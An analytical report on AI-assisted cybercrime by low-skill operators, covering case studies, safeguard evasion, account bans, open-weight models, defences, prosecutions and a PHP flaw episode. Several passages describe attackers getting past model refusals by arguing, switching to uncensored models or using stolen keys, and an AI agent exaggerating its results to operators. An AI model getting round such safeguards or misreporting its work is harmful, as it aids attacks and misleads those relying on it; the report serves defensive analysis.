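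One man with little understanding of programming had AI build him a tool for denial-of-service attacks. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model produced the basic tool but began to object as his purpose became obvious, and he had to argue with it to get each fix. A moderately skilled French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research into a program for stealing passwords and keys. He had a list of 9,180 addresses, and the files Talos recovered contained data from 54 targets, about 0.6% of the list. The most capable group built a scaffold that ran break-ins unattended from start to finish and succeeded against a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

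Another operator ran a bulk email business. He understood the trade well but was not a programmer, and he left nearly all the technical work to AI, sometimes with an instruction as short as "u do it". The AI built a platform for tens of millions of addresses. The platform's emails failed a standard authenticity check throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail began to restrict them. The AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced.

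This man would probably rate as fairly worrying on Anthropic's score, because he was ambitious and the model did most of the work. Talos looked instead at how well the result worked. Both findings can be right if skill makes little difference to what people attempt with AI but a large difference to whether it works. For low-skill operators, whether it works is closer to actual harm. But Talos's judgement is partly circular, because its researchers inferred skill from the same logs and code that showed how well the tool worked, so anyone whose tool worked badly would have looked unskilled.

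### The 2025 espionage campaign

The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 received the highest possible score, 100. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

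The group had Claude Code do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

This group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its attack tools were mostly standard ones that anyone can download, but it wrote its own scaffold, which connected those tools to many copies of Claude, kept track of progress and carried the work from one stage to the next.

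This makes the campaign good evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to measure danger, but it provides little evidence about beginners. Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated. Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything, which is much easier for a professional than for someone like BabidiGhost.

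The report drew a lot of criticism. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes more technical objections. Several researchers doubted that agents could complete long tasks without human help, and Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

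Doubts about long tasks look weaker now, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network in every completed run a year later. Beaumont's point holds up better, and it agrees with Anthropic's own description of the tools. The 80 to 90% estimate may be too high, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If the group did other work by hand, the true share was lower.

### Is orchestration a new skill?

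Guru and colleagues argue that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in "orchestration", meaning how well they get AI to carry out a whole operation, rather than in technical skill. The term covers both building a scaffold and directing one, which require different abilities.

Building a scaffold like the espionage group's takes programming skill and a good knowledge of how attacks proceed, but others can reuse it once it is built. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the group's way of working had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that free scaffolds now reproduce much of it. Beginners can use these instead of building their own, just as Blackhole's customers didn't have to write exploits.

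Directing an agent requires knowing what to ask for, noticing when a result is wrong and choosing what to do next. The best evidence on these skills comes from ordinary work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the subject of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written a program.

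Novices' sessions succeeded 15% of the time, counting only successes with firm evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. These rates compare sessions of the same type and value, so the gap doesn't just reflect experts choosing different tasks. The gap between software professionals and everyone else was much smaller, at 30% compared with 26%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for other users.

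If the same holds for attacks, directing an agent mostly requires knowing the subject, such as how company networks fit together, which data will sell and what a false result looks like. A former network technician who can't program might do well. A complete beginner would succeed about half as often as somebody with working knowledge, but that knowledge is much easier to acquire than the ability to write exploits, so orchestration replaces one requirement with a lower one.

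One weakness of the comparison is that Claude judged both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts. The study also excluded sessions that ran without a person present, which most resemble an attack scaffold.

The cases in Anthropic's September report do not establish that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarises the report that way. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. Some of the people involved also had training. Two members of one Chinese espionage operation were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

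### Did the accounts become more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts were rated high or critical, so the rise was almost entirely a shift from low to medium risk.

A modest change in scores could produce a jump of this size if many accounts were close to the boundary. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Raising the average by about six points would then be enough. The help people asked for shifted towards work inside networks, but not dramatically. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose 8.9% and automated data theft 6.2%, while capability building fell 12% and phishing 8.6%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and most activity still came early in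 an attack.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic became better at spotting people who were already inside a network, more of them would appear in the second half even if their real number stayed the same. For detection to account for the entire rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is a large improvement for six months, so part of the rise is probably real.

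The data cover only Anthropic, and attackers can switch providers. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members adopted Claude in large numbers from January 2026, which falls in the second half of the period the data cover. If more serious attackers moved to Claude from other companies' models at the same time, Anthropic's banned accounts would look more dangerous even if the wider population of attackers had not changed. Attackers who use only open-weight models do not appear in Anthropic's records.

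The person using an account is also not always its owner. Attackers increasingly steal the keys that let companies' software use an AI model, and whatever they do with them appears under the customer's name. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Bans and risk scores assigned to accounts can miss such people or fall on the wrong customer.

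Anthropic devised the score, and outsiders can't check it against the accounts. It relies partly on the company's automatic misuse filters, so any change to the filters during the year could have changed the scores for identical behaviour. The finding that the way people used Claude made no difference to their risk is also odd, because using a coding agent adds points to the score. People who used only the chat window must have gained more points for other things, unless the points for coding agents add little to the total.

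Verizon compared Anthropic's banned accounts with actual breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods the account holders asked about, but its share of breaches had barely changed in several years. AI may have improved the grammar of the emails without getting more people to fall for them. Exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32% of the methods and was the starting point of 31% of breaches, making it the most common starting point for the first time. In the press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, Verizon says AI has helped attackers cut the time they need to exploit a known weakness from months to hours. In the report's section on AI, Verizon concludes more cautiously that AI mainly automates techniques defenders can already detect.

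The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Verizon. This period overlaps with the first six months of Anthropic's data and only the beginning of the second six, when the share of riskier accounts rose. Verizon's 2027 edition, covering breaches up to October 2026, will be the first that can show whether that rise affected victims.

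## What still limits low-skill operators

The man with the CV got into 14 companies and BabidiGhost took control of more than a thousand dashboards, but there is no evidence that either earned much. Operators with a working agent still have to keep the AI provider from stopping them, find victims whose defences fail, avoid arrest and turn what they take into money.

### Safeguards

From late 2024, crime forum members complained that ways around mainstream chatbots' refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a determined person can often get past safeguards, but that the extra time and cost discourage beginners and make it harder for criminals to build large operations on someone else's model. They suggest tracking the price of fake nude images to measure how much safeguards hinder misuse, presumably because customers would stop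 paying if any chatbot made such images on request.

In the recovered logs, model refusals seem to have done little to stop attackers. Claude and Codex blocked the man with the CV ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past most of the blocks. BabidiGhost's model refused 0.7% of his requests. Cisco Talos also found that refusals did little in the logs it collected, whichever company's model the attacker used.

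Both findings can be true, because long logs exist only for people who kept going. For example, 1,000 beginners might ask a chatbot to help them attack a company, and 900 might give up the same evening because it refuses. If the other 100 persist and meet a refusal in only one session out of a hundred, anyone who recovers their logs will think the safeguards hardly matter, although they stopped nine in ten beginners. Nobody has published the real proportion, and only the AI companies have the records to work it out. The forum evidence has the opposite bias, since people who get what they want from a chatbot have less reason to post about it.

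Safeguards probably limit the trade in criminal AI services more than they limit one stubborn person with an agent. Somebody selling a crime chatbot needs it to work for every customer, month after month, while the man with the CV only needed his own requests to go through that day. A way around the safeguards that fails after a week is worthless as a product, but a week is long enough for several break-ins.

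### Why attackers look like testers

Companies pay security professionals to attack their networks. These testers look for the same exposed services as criminals, try the same known weaknesses and often write similar code. The difference is the owner's consent, which a model cannot reliably check. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios he had hoped for more protection from the models, but said they were "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who do this work for a living.

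This probably explains why most of the ten blocks came when the man with the CV asked how to make money from his stolen data. His break-in gave the models much less evidence of criminal intent. A security tester also looks for weaknesses, but reports them to the company and has no reason to put a price on its customer records.

According to Help Net Security, the researchers who recovered his logs think it may be impossible to reliably tell attackers' requests from legitimate ones, and that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers. A rough calculation supports this view. If 50 of every 10,000 security requests came from attackers, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would stop 45 attackers' requests and about 500 legitimate ones.

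Providers can avoid this trade-off by checking the person instead of the request. OpenAI vets people who want broader access to GPT-6.2 Astra's security abilities, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every hacking operation it had disrupted since December 2025 used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. It found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

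That is encouraging, but restricted access is only one possible reason. Mythos appeared partway through the period, and attackers may not have needed it, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had already solved all of RAND's challenges. Also, Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

### Account bans

A provider that recognises an attacker can close his account, but criminals trade accounts. Hughes and colleagues found a lively market in resold chatbot accounts, along with requests for help evading bans. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), a security company's review of its own casework, reports that forum sellers also offer access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. KELA's *2026 AI Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts more than 49,700 active login cookies for AI services on dark-web markets. These small files keep a user logged in, so whoever holds one may be able to use the account. KELA,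 which sells monitoring of such markets, doesn't say how many were sold or how buyers used them.

Using a stolen AI key probably delays a ban and makes it easier to recover from, because the key belongs to a real customer. In one case Anthropic describes, an intruder stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A ban still hinders beginners because they have to find another account. Many of the sellers are frauds, so beginners who can't tell a real offer from a fake one may lose their money several times. They may also tell a seller more about themselves than they should.

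### Open-weight models

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can refuse their requests or ban them. KELA reports that criminals are moving from the leading commercial models to open-weight ones such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, but its summary gives no figures for how many.

Evidence suggests that most low-skill operators still rely on closed models. According to Axios, the hackers in the Talos logs used mostly closed models. In the Cambridge study, forum members who tried offline models found them slower and much less useful, and running them took considerable computing power. A beginner without a powerful machine has to rent one or pay a company that hosts the model, and either provider can cut off access.

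Attackers' preference for closed models reflects poorly on the companies that make them, because attackers would have a stronger reason to put up with slower, weaker models if the commercial ones refused them consistently. Talos saw one operator switch after a long argument with a model that kept refusing to help him find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He moved to an uncensored model, which did the work. His agent later copied the database of at least one application, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

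Refusals slowed him down but did not stop him. Their value therefore depends on how far the freely available models lag behind. In mid-2026, the British AI Security Institute estimated that lag at four to seven months for security tasks.

### Ordinary defences

The best evidence that basic security still works against low-skill attackers comes from a man who got into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the first-hand account from Amazon's researchers, rates his skill as low to medium. The firewalls he got into were protected only by weak passwords, with no second check such as a code sent to a phone.

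He was much less successful after that. He took over the central account systems of several organisations, but he largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. His notes recorded that the owners had already repaired the weaknesses or closed the connections he needed. One set of notes described a victim's key systems as "well-protected". The AI gave him accurate commands, but he could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan.

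An agent that reads its own error messages, as in the autumn cases, would cope better with that last problem. But once the owner has repaired a weakness, the agent has to find another. The models that beat the Zero Energy test network devised their own techniques, but SOCRadar found no previously unknown vulnerability in BabidiGhost's operation, and the banks he attacked mostly kept him out.

The failure rates in the Talos logs are also high. One operator tried passwords on more than 8,800 control pages of a file-sharing program and got into 68, or 0.8%. Another, possibly a junior tester, had his agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website without a successful login.

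Low success rates don't protect everyone, because attempts take little effort. When the firewall attacker met good defences, he moved on to less protected targets. A second login check therefore protects the company that has it but may send the attacker to one that doesn't. The total number of victims falls only when fewer easy targets remain.

Defences that depend on quick reactions are under more strain than those already in place when an attack begins, such as strong passwords. On 10 June 2026 the US agency CISA gave federal bodies three days to repair the most dangerous flaws, citing AI as one reason. Sophos lists two flaws that attackers exploited even faster this year, one within 24 hours of the publication of demonstration code and the other within 36 hours of its disclosure. Nobody has shown that AI was responsible in either case, but a company that took the full three days would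 have been too late for both.

Sophos, which has more than 625,000 customers, concludes that AI has changed the speed of attacks more than their nature. Intruders still have to get in, move between machines and carry data out through channels that defenders can watch. This conclusion is weaker because Sophos sells such defences and, by its own account, seldom sees AI use in its data, so it can't compare attacks run by agents with other attacks.

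Watching those channels also takes staff. In one two-week study, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per organisation. One of those alerts led to the discovery of a real password theft. A company with staff to read 50 alerts in two weeks will probably notice a clumsy agent, but a company that never opens the alerts gains nothing from the software.

Some groups have started using agents to evade detection, but the two cases here look like the work of skilled operators, not beginners. In May 2026 Sophos found about a dozen agents on a customer's network writing malware and testing it against three companies' security products. The agents recorded near-universal success in their notes, which the evidence did not fully support, but the operator later used the results to deploy ransomware. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents rebuilt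 its malware whenever a security product detected it.

Decoys, which are fake systems and files planted for intruders to find, may give defenders an advantage. Biasini recommends them, and Sophos cites a test in which one decoy system made attackers use 149% more resources than conventional defences did. A human intruder might sense that something was wrong, but an agent may keep spending its owner's money on the fake, and a novice owner would struggle to notice.

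### Arrest

Several publicly reported prosecutions of young people who used AI come from Japan. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports that police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 who had allegedly bought other people's logins and card details and used a program made with ChatGPT to open accounts with the phone company Rakuten Mobile.

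In January 2025 attackers targeted the membership records of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. The company said the data of about 7.29 million members might have leaked. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that the first person arrested, a 17-year-old boy, had announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. He had used ChatGPT to develop the program, which he shared in a group chat. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026), police later arrested an 18-year-old who allegedly sent more than 7.24 million commands to the company's server in three days. He denies some of the allegations.

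A third case concerns Bandai Channel, an animation streaming service. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a boy in his last year of junior high school cancelled 46,812 customers' accounts using a program he had made with ChatGPT. The company kept blocking him, and he changed his internet address about 30 times to continue, but police traced him through communication records.

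Few of these boys were low-skill operators. The first Kaikatsu suspect had won an award in a cybersecurity contest, and the 18-year-old had come third in one. The Bandai boy had been programming since about the fourth grade and found the flaw himself. The closest to a novice may be a sixth-grade pupil who police believe may have taken part in the Kaikatsu attack. He would have been using a kit that somebody else had built and shared.

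The clearest case of an unskilled person convicted over AI-made malware is still that of Ryuki Hayashi, who asked chatbots for ransomware in 2023. He told police he wanted easy money, according to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024). He was charged with creating malware, so prosecutors did not need to show that there was a victim. His suspended sentence is the only final outcome among these cases. In July 2026 the first Kaikatsu suspect was still going through a juvenile court hearing, and police had referred a 19-year-old to prosecutors for compiling the stolen records.

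Police learned of the Kaikatsu programmer's role in February 2025 while investigating another group of minors. They first arrested him that November, for allegedly buying Pokémon cards with somebody else's credit card, and arrested him over the attack in December. They first arrested the 18-year-old in June 2026, for allegedly registering a phone line under another person's name. Arrests for the attacks were slow. The Bandai arrest came eight months after the attack, and the 18-year-old's arrest for his attack came nearly 18 months after it. Arrests this slow can stop a second attack or deter others, but they came too late to protect the 46,812 customers.

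It has even less effect across borders. The published logs included the name of the man with the CV and indicated that he was in Ethiopia, but Help Net Security's account mentions no arrest.

### Why agents leave records

An agent's log can be used as evidence because it contains the operator's instructions in his own words, which someone breaking in by hand would seldom write down. The scaffold typically keeps this log on the operator's machine, and a commercial provider may have a copy of the requests. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to observe criminals.

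Agents don't prevent careless mistakes either, because they do what the operator asks, and a careless operator doesn't know what to ask. The firewall attacker left even stolen passwords and victims' data unencrypted on his open server. A French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report, though far from a beginner, exposed his own server's address and several of his access codes. The Kaikatsu boy's announcement on social media was a decision about his reputation, and technical help would not have prevented it.

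### Cashing out

The Rakuten Mobile case is unusual because both the quantity sold and the price were reported. Three schoolboys allegedly sold at least 2,500 phone contracts for about 7.5 million yen (roughly $50,000), or about $20 per contract. That is a lot of money for schoolboys, even though they had to share it and pay for the stolen logins and card details. They could sell at that price because a phone contract in somebody else's name is ready to use.

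Lists of names and addresses are much harder to sell. In July 2026, a year and a half after the Kaikatsu attack, Jiji Press reported that no misuse of the data had been confirmed. A buyer still has to commit fraud with the list, and most people on it won't respond, as happened with BabidiGhost's fake tax fines. Sellers can also sell the same list repeatedly, which lowers its value to each buyer.

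Experienced criminals have to build a business to make money from stolen data. Anthropic described a French-speaking criminal who ran an online shop for payment card records, with a searchable database and a map of the victims' addresses. Others make the victim pay, like the group that took more than a terabyte from a technology company and posted it on a public website to force a ransom. AI may help with the demand, since Sophos strongly suspects that a ransomware gang used it to write an analysis of the legal risks in one victim's stolen files.

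A beginner could try the same, but he has to persuade a company that he is dangerous, and a victim with good lawyers may refuse. Some unskilled people take a legal route instead and send AI-written reports to companies that reward people for finding flaws. Talos thinks these reports are probably worth little, because the senders can't answer questions about them.

Collecting the money is another obstacle. Cryptocurrency avoids banks, but payments on most of these systems are public, which let researchers count WormGPT's takings. Cash requires people to collect it in person. In a fake investment scheme that Sophos investigated, a British victim worried about keeping almost £20,000 at home. Within 24 hours, the fraudsters' courier arrived with a receipt bearing a real financial firm's name.

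Some schemes need neither a buyer nor a ransom payment. One operator in the Talos logs took over other people's computers through weak passwords and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which went straight to his wallet. Up to 582 machines mined for him at once. AI ran on his servers, but Talos could not connect it to the mining tools, and criminals had been making money this way for years before agents existed.

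## How far the threat may grow

A forecast of AI-assisted crime can come out very large or fairly modest, depending on whether it counts break-ins or crimes that pay. A simple model connects the two:

paid crimes = people who try × targets each × success rate × share cashed out

The first three factors multiplied together give the number of break-ins. The last is the share of break-ins from which somebody makes money. All the numbers in this example are invented:

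| | People who try | Targets each | Success rate | Break-ins | Share cashed out | Paid crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| With agents | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |

Break-ins rise fiftyfold, from 100 to 5,000, while paid crimes rise fivefold, from 20 to 100. The share of break-ins that criminals cash out falls because agents help much less with selling stolen data than with getting it, and because buyers pay less when more of it is for sale. That share would have to fall to 0.4% to keep paid crimes at 20. Difficulty in cashing out can therefore greatly slow the growth of paid crime without stopping it.

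A break-in harms the victim even when the criminal makes no money, because the company still has to investigate, repair its systems and warn its customers. If an unprofitable break-in costs the victim $10,000 and a profitable one $50,000 (again, made-up figures), total losses in the example rise from $1.8 million to $54 million. This thirtyfold increase is much closer to the growth in break-ins than to the growth in criminals' income.

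The multiplication also leaves out the factors' effects on one another. If only 2,000 companies had a weakness that these agents could exploit, many of the 5,000 break-ins would be at companies that had already been broken into, and the number of victims could rise at most twentyfold. Repeat break-ins would also lower the thieves' income, since the second thief would have the same data to sell as the first.

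The cost of the AI also affects which attacks are profitable. The Chinese-speaking hacker's agents, which studied each shop separately, cost about $50 per break-in. At that price the 5,000 break-ins would cost $250,000, so each of the 100 paid crimes would have to bring in $2,500 to cover the AI bill. At BabidiGhost's 2.5 cents per dashboard, each would have to bring in $1.25. Attacks that repeat one method on a long list of targets can therefore be profitable even for someone who is bad at selling, while careful attacks on individual companies are profitable only for someone who sells well or uses a stolen AI account.

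The published cases suggest realistic values for two of the factors. These operators each tried far more than 100 targets, and their success rates of 8% and 5.5% are close to the invented 5%, although these rates come from campaigns that worked well enough to attract attention. Nobody has good figures for the number of people who try or the share who get paid.

### The argument from history

People who expect agents to change little often appeal to the history of kits and rented attacks. Their argument has four premises:

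1. Ready-made tools brought in many people who could not have attacked anyone unaided.

2. Most of those people did little harm.

3. A few did a great deal.

4. Agents are another ready-made tool, so the same will happen again.

The first premise is well supported for booters, whose customers needed no skill. The evidence is weaker for virus construction kits, since a beginner in 1992 could already download finished viruses. Agents might widen the pool further because someone with an ordinary AI subscription never has to find a criminal seller. But many newcomers to the forums want company as much as tools, so an agent would not satisfy some of them.

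Unemployment could matter more than either. From the middle of 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw growing anxiety on the forums about AI eliminating programming jobs. They suggest that some of the most important policies for limiting cybercrime may not involve the police, and mention the consequences of a disrupted labour market. If programmers turned to crime after losing their jobs, more people would attempt it, but most of these programmers would not be low-skill operators.

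The second premise depends on why kit users did so little harm. Kits produced code that antivirus companies could recognise, and a kit could not adjust when something went wrong. Agents largely can, because they read the error message and try something else. They also make attacks harder to recognise. Hughes and colleagues point out that defenders rely heavily on spotting patterns, which exist because criminals reuse scripts, fake websites and messages. Generative AI can vary all of these, so the patterns become harder to find.

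An agent can write the same attack in many different ways, but all of them will fail on a server whose owner has installed the update that fixes the weakness. Most of the weaknesses in the autumn cases were old. Agents make attack tools harder to recognise, but a company can still protect itself by fixing the weaknesses that the tools exploit.

The second premise is also about the average user, and agents have probably increased the damage an average user can do. Viruses made with the Virus Creation Laboratory usually barely spread, but BabidiGhost got into more than a thousand companies' dashboards. The premise still looks sound in terms of money, because his known takings were small.

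The third premise is true, but the few people who did great harm with kits were mostly either capable suppliers, such as the creators of Blackhole and Mirai, or users who got lucky, such as Jan de Wit. Police could act against the suppliers, and Blackhole collapsed after its author was arrested. Agents have no comparable single supplier. An AI company can close an account, but BabidiGhost kept working after his provider cut him off.

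Open-weight models make this harder still. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that attackers can use open models that are about as capable as closed ones and less expensive, though they may be harder to set up. The British AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that "about as capable" slightly overstates their ability. But the lag only delays the problem, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

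The fourth premise is that agents are one more tool, and the fall in prices is the best reason to doubt it. Kits had already made standard attacks cheap, but they did not reduce the cost of having someone spend a day on one particular company. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents work day and night for a fraction of what human attackers cost, which he believes "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation".

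If the cost of a careful break-in fell from $50 to $5, each crime that made money in the invented example would cost $250 instead of $2,500, and many more people could profit even if they failed to sell 98% of what they stole. Costs seem to be falling quickly. On the Zero Energy test network, the median cost fell by more than half between one OpenAI model and the next.

### Defenders have agents too

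The historical argument also leaves out how defense has changed. In the 1990s a few antivirus companies did most of the defending, and everyone else waited for their updates. Now any company can have an agent look for weaknesses in its own systems. Sperisen and colleagues accept that AI may be strengthening defenders too, and that tests measuring only attacks don't capture this. Their own results on practice machines have this limitation, because no agent was protecting those machines.

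In July 2026 an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face first turned to a closed model for help, but the model refused because of its safeguards. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help fend off the attack. Opponents of restrictions on open models cite the case as evidence that such models help defenders more than attackers, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that open models could lead to widespread and devastating attacks.

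The Hugging Face case supports only part of the first view. The defender needed a model that would not refuse, but a closed model with vetted access for security staff would also have worked if the company had arranged access before the attack. Small companies, however, are the least likely to have done so.

In another case from October, an autonomous agent attacked OpenCode, a programming platform, for about 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700. In most of the published cases, the stolen data had to be sold before it was worth anything, but these attackers could spend what they found immediately. If more thefts take this form, the share cashed out may not fall as far as the invented example assumes.

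### "Don't panic" and "a new world"

Researchers' conclusions seem hard to reconcile. Hughes and colleagues' main advice to industry, policymakers and the police is "don't panic". Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Snorre Fagerland, who found the Chinese-speaking hacker, told Reuters, "It's a new world now."

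The advice not to panic rests on an account of how criminals adopt technology. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill is now a minor part of most criminal businesses. The criminal underground rarely invents cutting-edge technology, leaving that to universities, security companies and governments. It adapts mature products, but slowly, because criminals have no investors to fund them through failed experiments and legitimate employers tend to hire away their best people. On this account, a new tool takes years to change a criminal trade, and most attempts to use it fail.

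Their confidence extends only to the middle of 2026 and to the technical side of cybercrime, and they accept that a major innovation could spread from a small group to everyone else. They also suggest that their findings may reflect that most ordinary companies have not managed to automate whole jobs with agents, and they expect new criminal markets to appear if companies succeed. Meanwhile, they want AI companies to keep improving their safeguards, which they credit with some of the lack of disruption.

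Sperisen and colleagues base their claim about capability on an agent that solved all of their challenges for under $20 in total. In the model, this result concerns the success rate against neglected systems. It doesn't show how many people will attempt attacks or whether any of them will earn money.

According to Claims Journal, Fagerland regards the campaign he watched as real evidence that commercially available agents can carry out a complex intrusion from start to finish with no human help. Of the other operators he observed, one stole a large quantity of credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. His sample is about two dozen people who left their software exposed, so it can't show how common such people are.

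Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. The Cambridge forum data end on 10 July 2026, and RAND's retest used models available in April. The hacker Fagerland observed started on 25 September, so the forum study cannot contradict anything Fagerland saw. Established criminals may also have started to catch up by then. In August, Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to break into seven organisations.

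The three groups also studied different people. Hughes and colleagues read forum members' posts, RAND's researchers stood in for novices, and Fagerland watched people who had made a mistake. All three studies could have missed careful beginners with ordinary subscriptions.

The three also measured different things. The Cambridge researchers looked for a change in criminal businesses, which is closest to the number of paid crimes. RAND measured success on practice machines, and Fagerland counted break-ins. If break-ins rose fiftyfold and paid crimes rose fivefold, all three could find support for their views.

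Even if researchers had all studied the same people in the same month, they would still disagree about whether a lack of skill limits cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues believe that it was not what held most cybercrime back, so an agent that supplies skill removes an obstacle that hardly mattered. This is convincing for booters, spam and stolen accounts, where customers could already rent what they lacked. It is much less convincing for break-ins at individual companies, where ransomware gangs interviewed their affiliates because people who could do the work were scarce. If agents make such people plentiful, newcomers should eventually fill the forums, selling access to companies at falling prices. Nobody had reported this by July 2026.

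### What the totals for 2026 can show

The obvious way to test these forecasts is to count all break-ins, but the broadest figures arrive late. Verizon's 2026 report stops at October 2025, before any of the cases in which an agent did nearly all of a beginner's work, so it can't confirm or refute the forecasts.

More recent evidence is less exact. The British National Cyber Security Centre described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which could mean a third more or ten times as many. Daniel Miessler's list has more than twice as many AI hacking incidents for 2026 as for 2025, partly because people were paying more attention. Neither source suggests a fiftyfold rise in break-ins, though a list of reported incidents would miss most small ones and may include a single campaign against 1,000 dashboards as one entry.

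Automated sensors give much larger numbers because they record every attempt. These numbers mainly reflect the first two factors of the model, the number of people and the number of targets each person tries. An episode in October 2026 showed that such counts are a poor measure of harm.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the security team Calif developed working exploits earlier this year with some help from AI, then informed the foundation that maintains PHP. On 21 October, the foundation published fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell.

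Researchers saw the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, before the fixes came out, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By the next day the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had yet worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japanese banks went offline anyway, presumably as a precaution, so the fear of an attack was itself disruptive.

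Security companies run decoy servers, which record attacks without putting a real business at risk. Three sets of counts from the following days, the first of them reported in SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, differ a great deal:

| Who counted | Up to | Attempts | Internet addresses | Successes on decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | 26 October | over 50,000 | over 600 | – |
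| CrowdSec | 25 October | – | 1,187 | – |
| GreyNoise | 28 October | 209,276 | 414 | 2 |

The number of attempts a company records depends on how many sensors it has and where they are. GreyNoise recorded about 500 attempts per address and the Delft laboratory about 80, so neither total can be used to estimate how many people were attacking. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the number of new addresses stayed flat at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. If the attacks had been spreading among beginners, that number would more likely have risen.

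GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports two successes, both from a single address. The success rate was about one in 100,000 attempts, but this is not meaningful by itself, because only attempts against deliberately vulnerable decoys could count as successes. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys that he had made as easy as possible to attack. His result shows that the flaws were exploitable, but not that an attack would work on an ordinary server.

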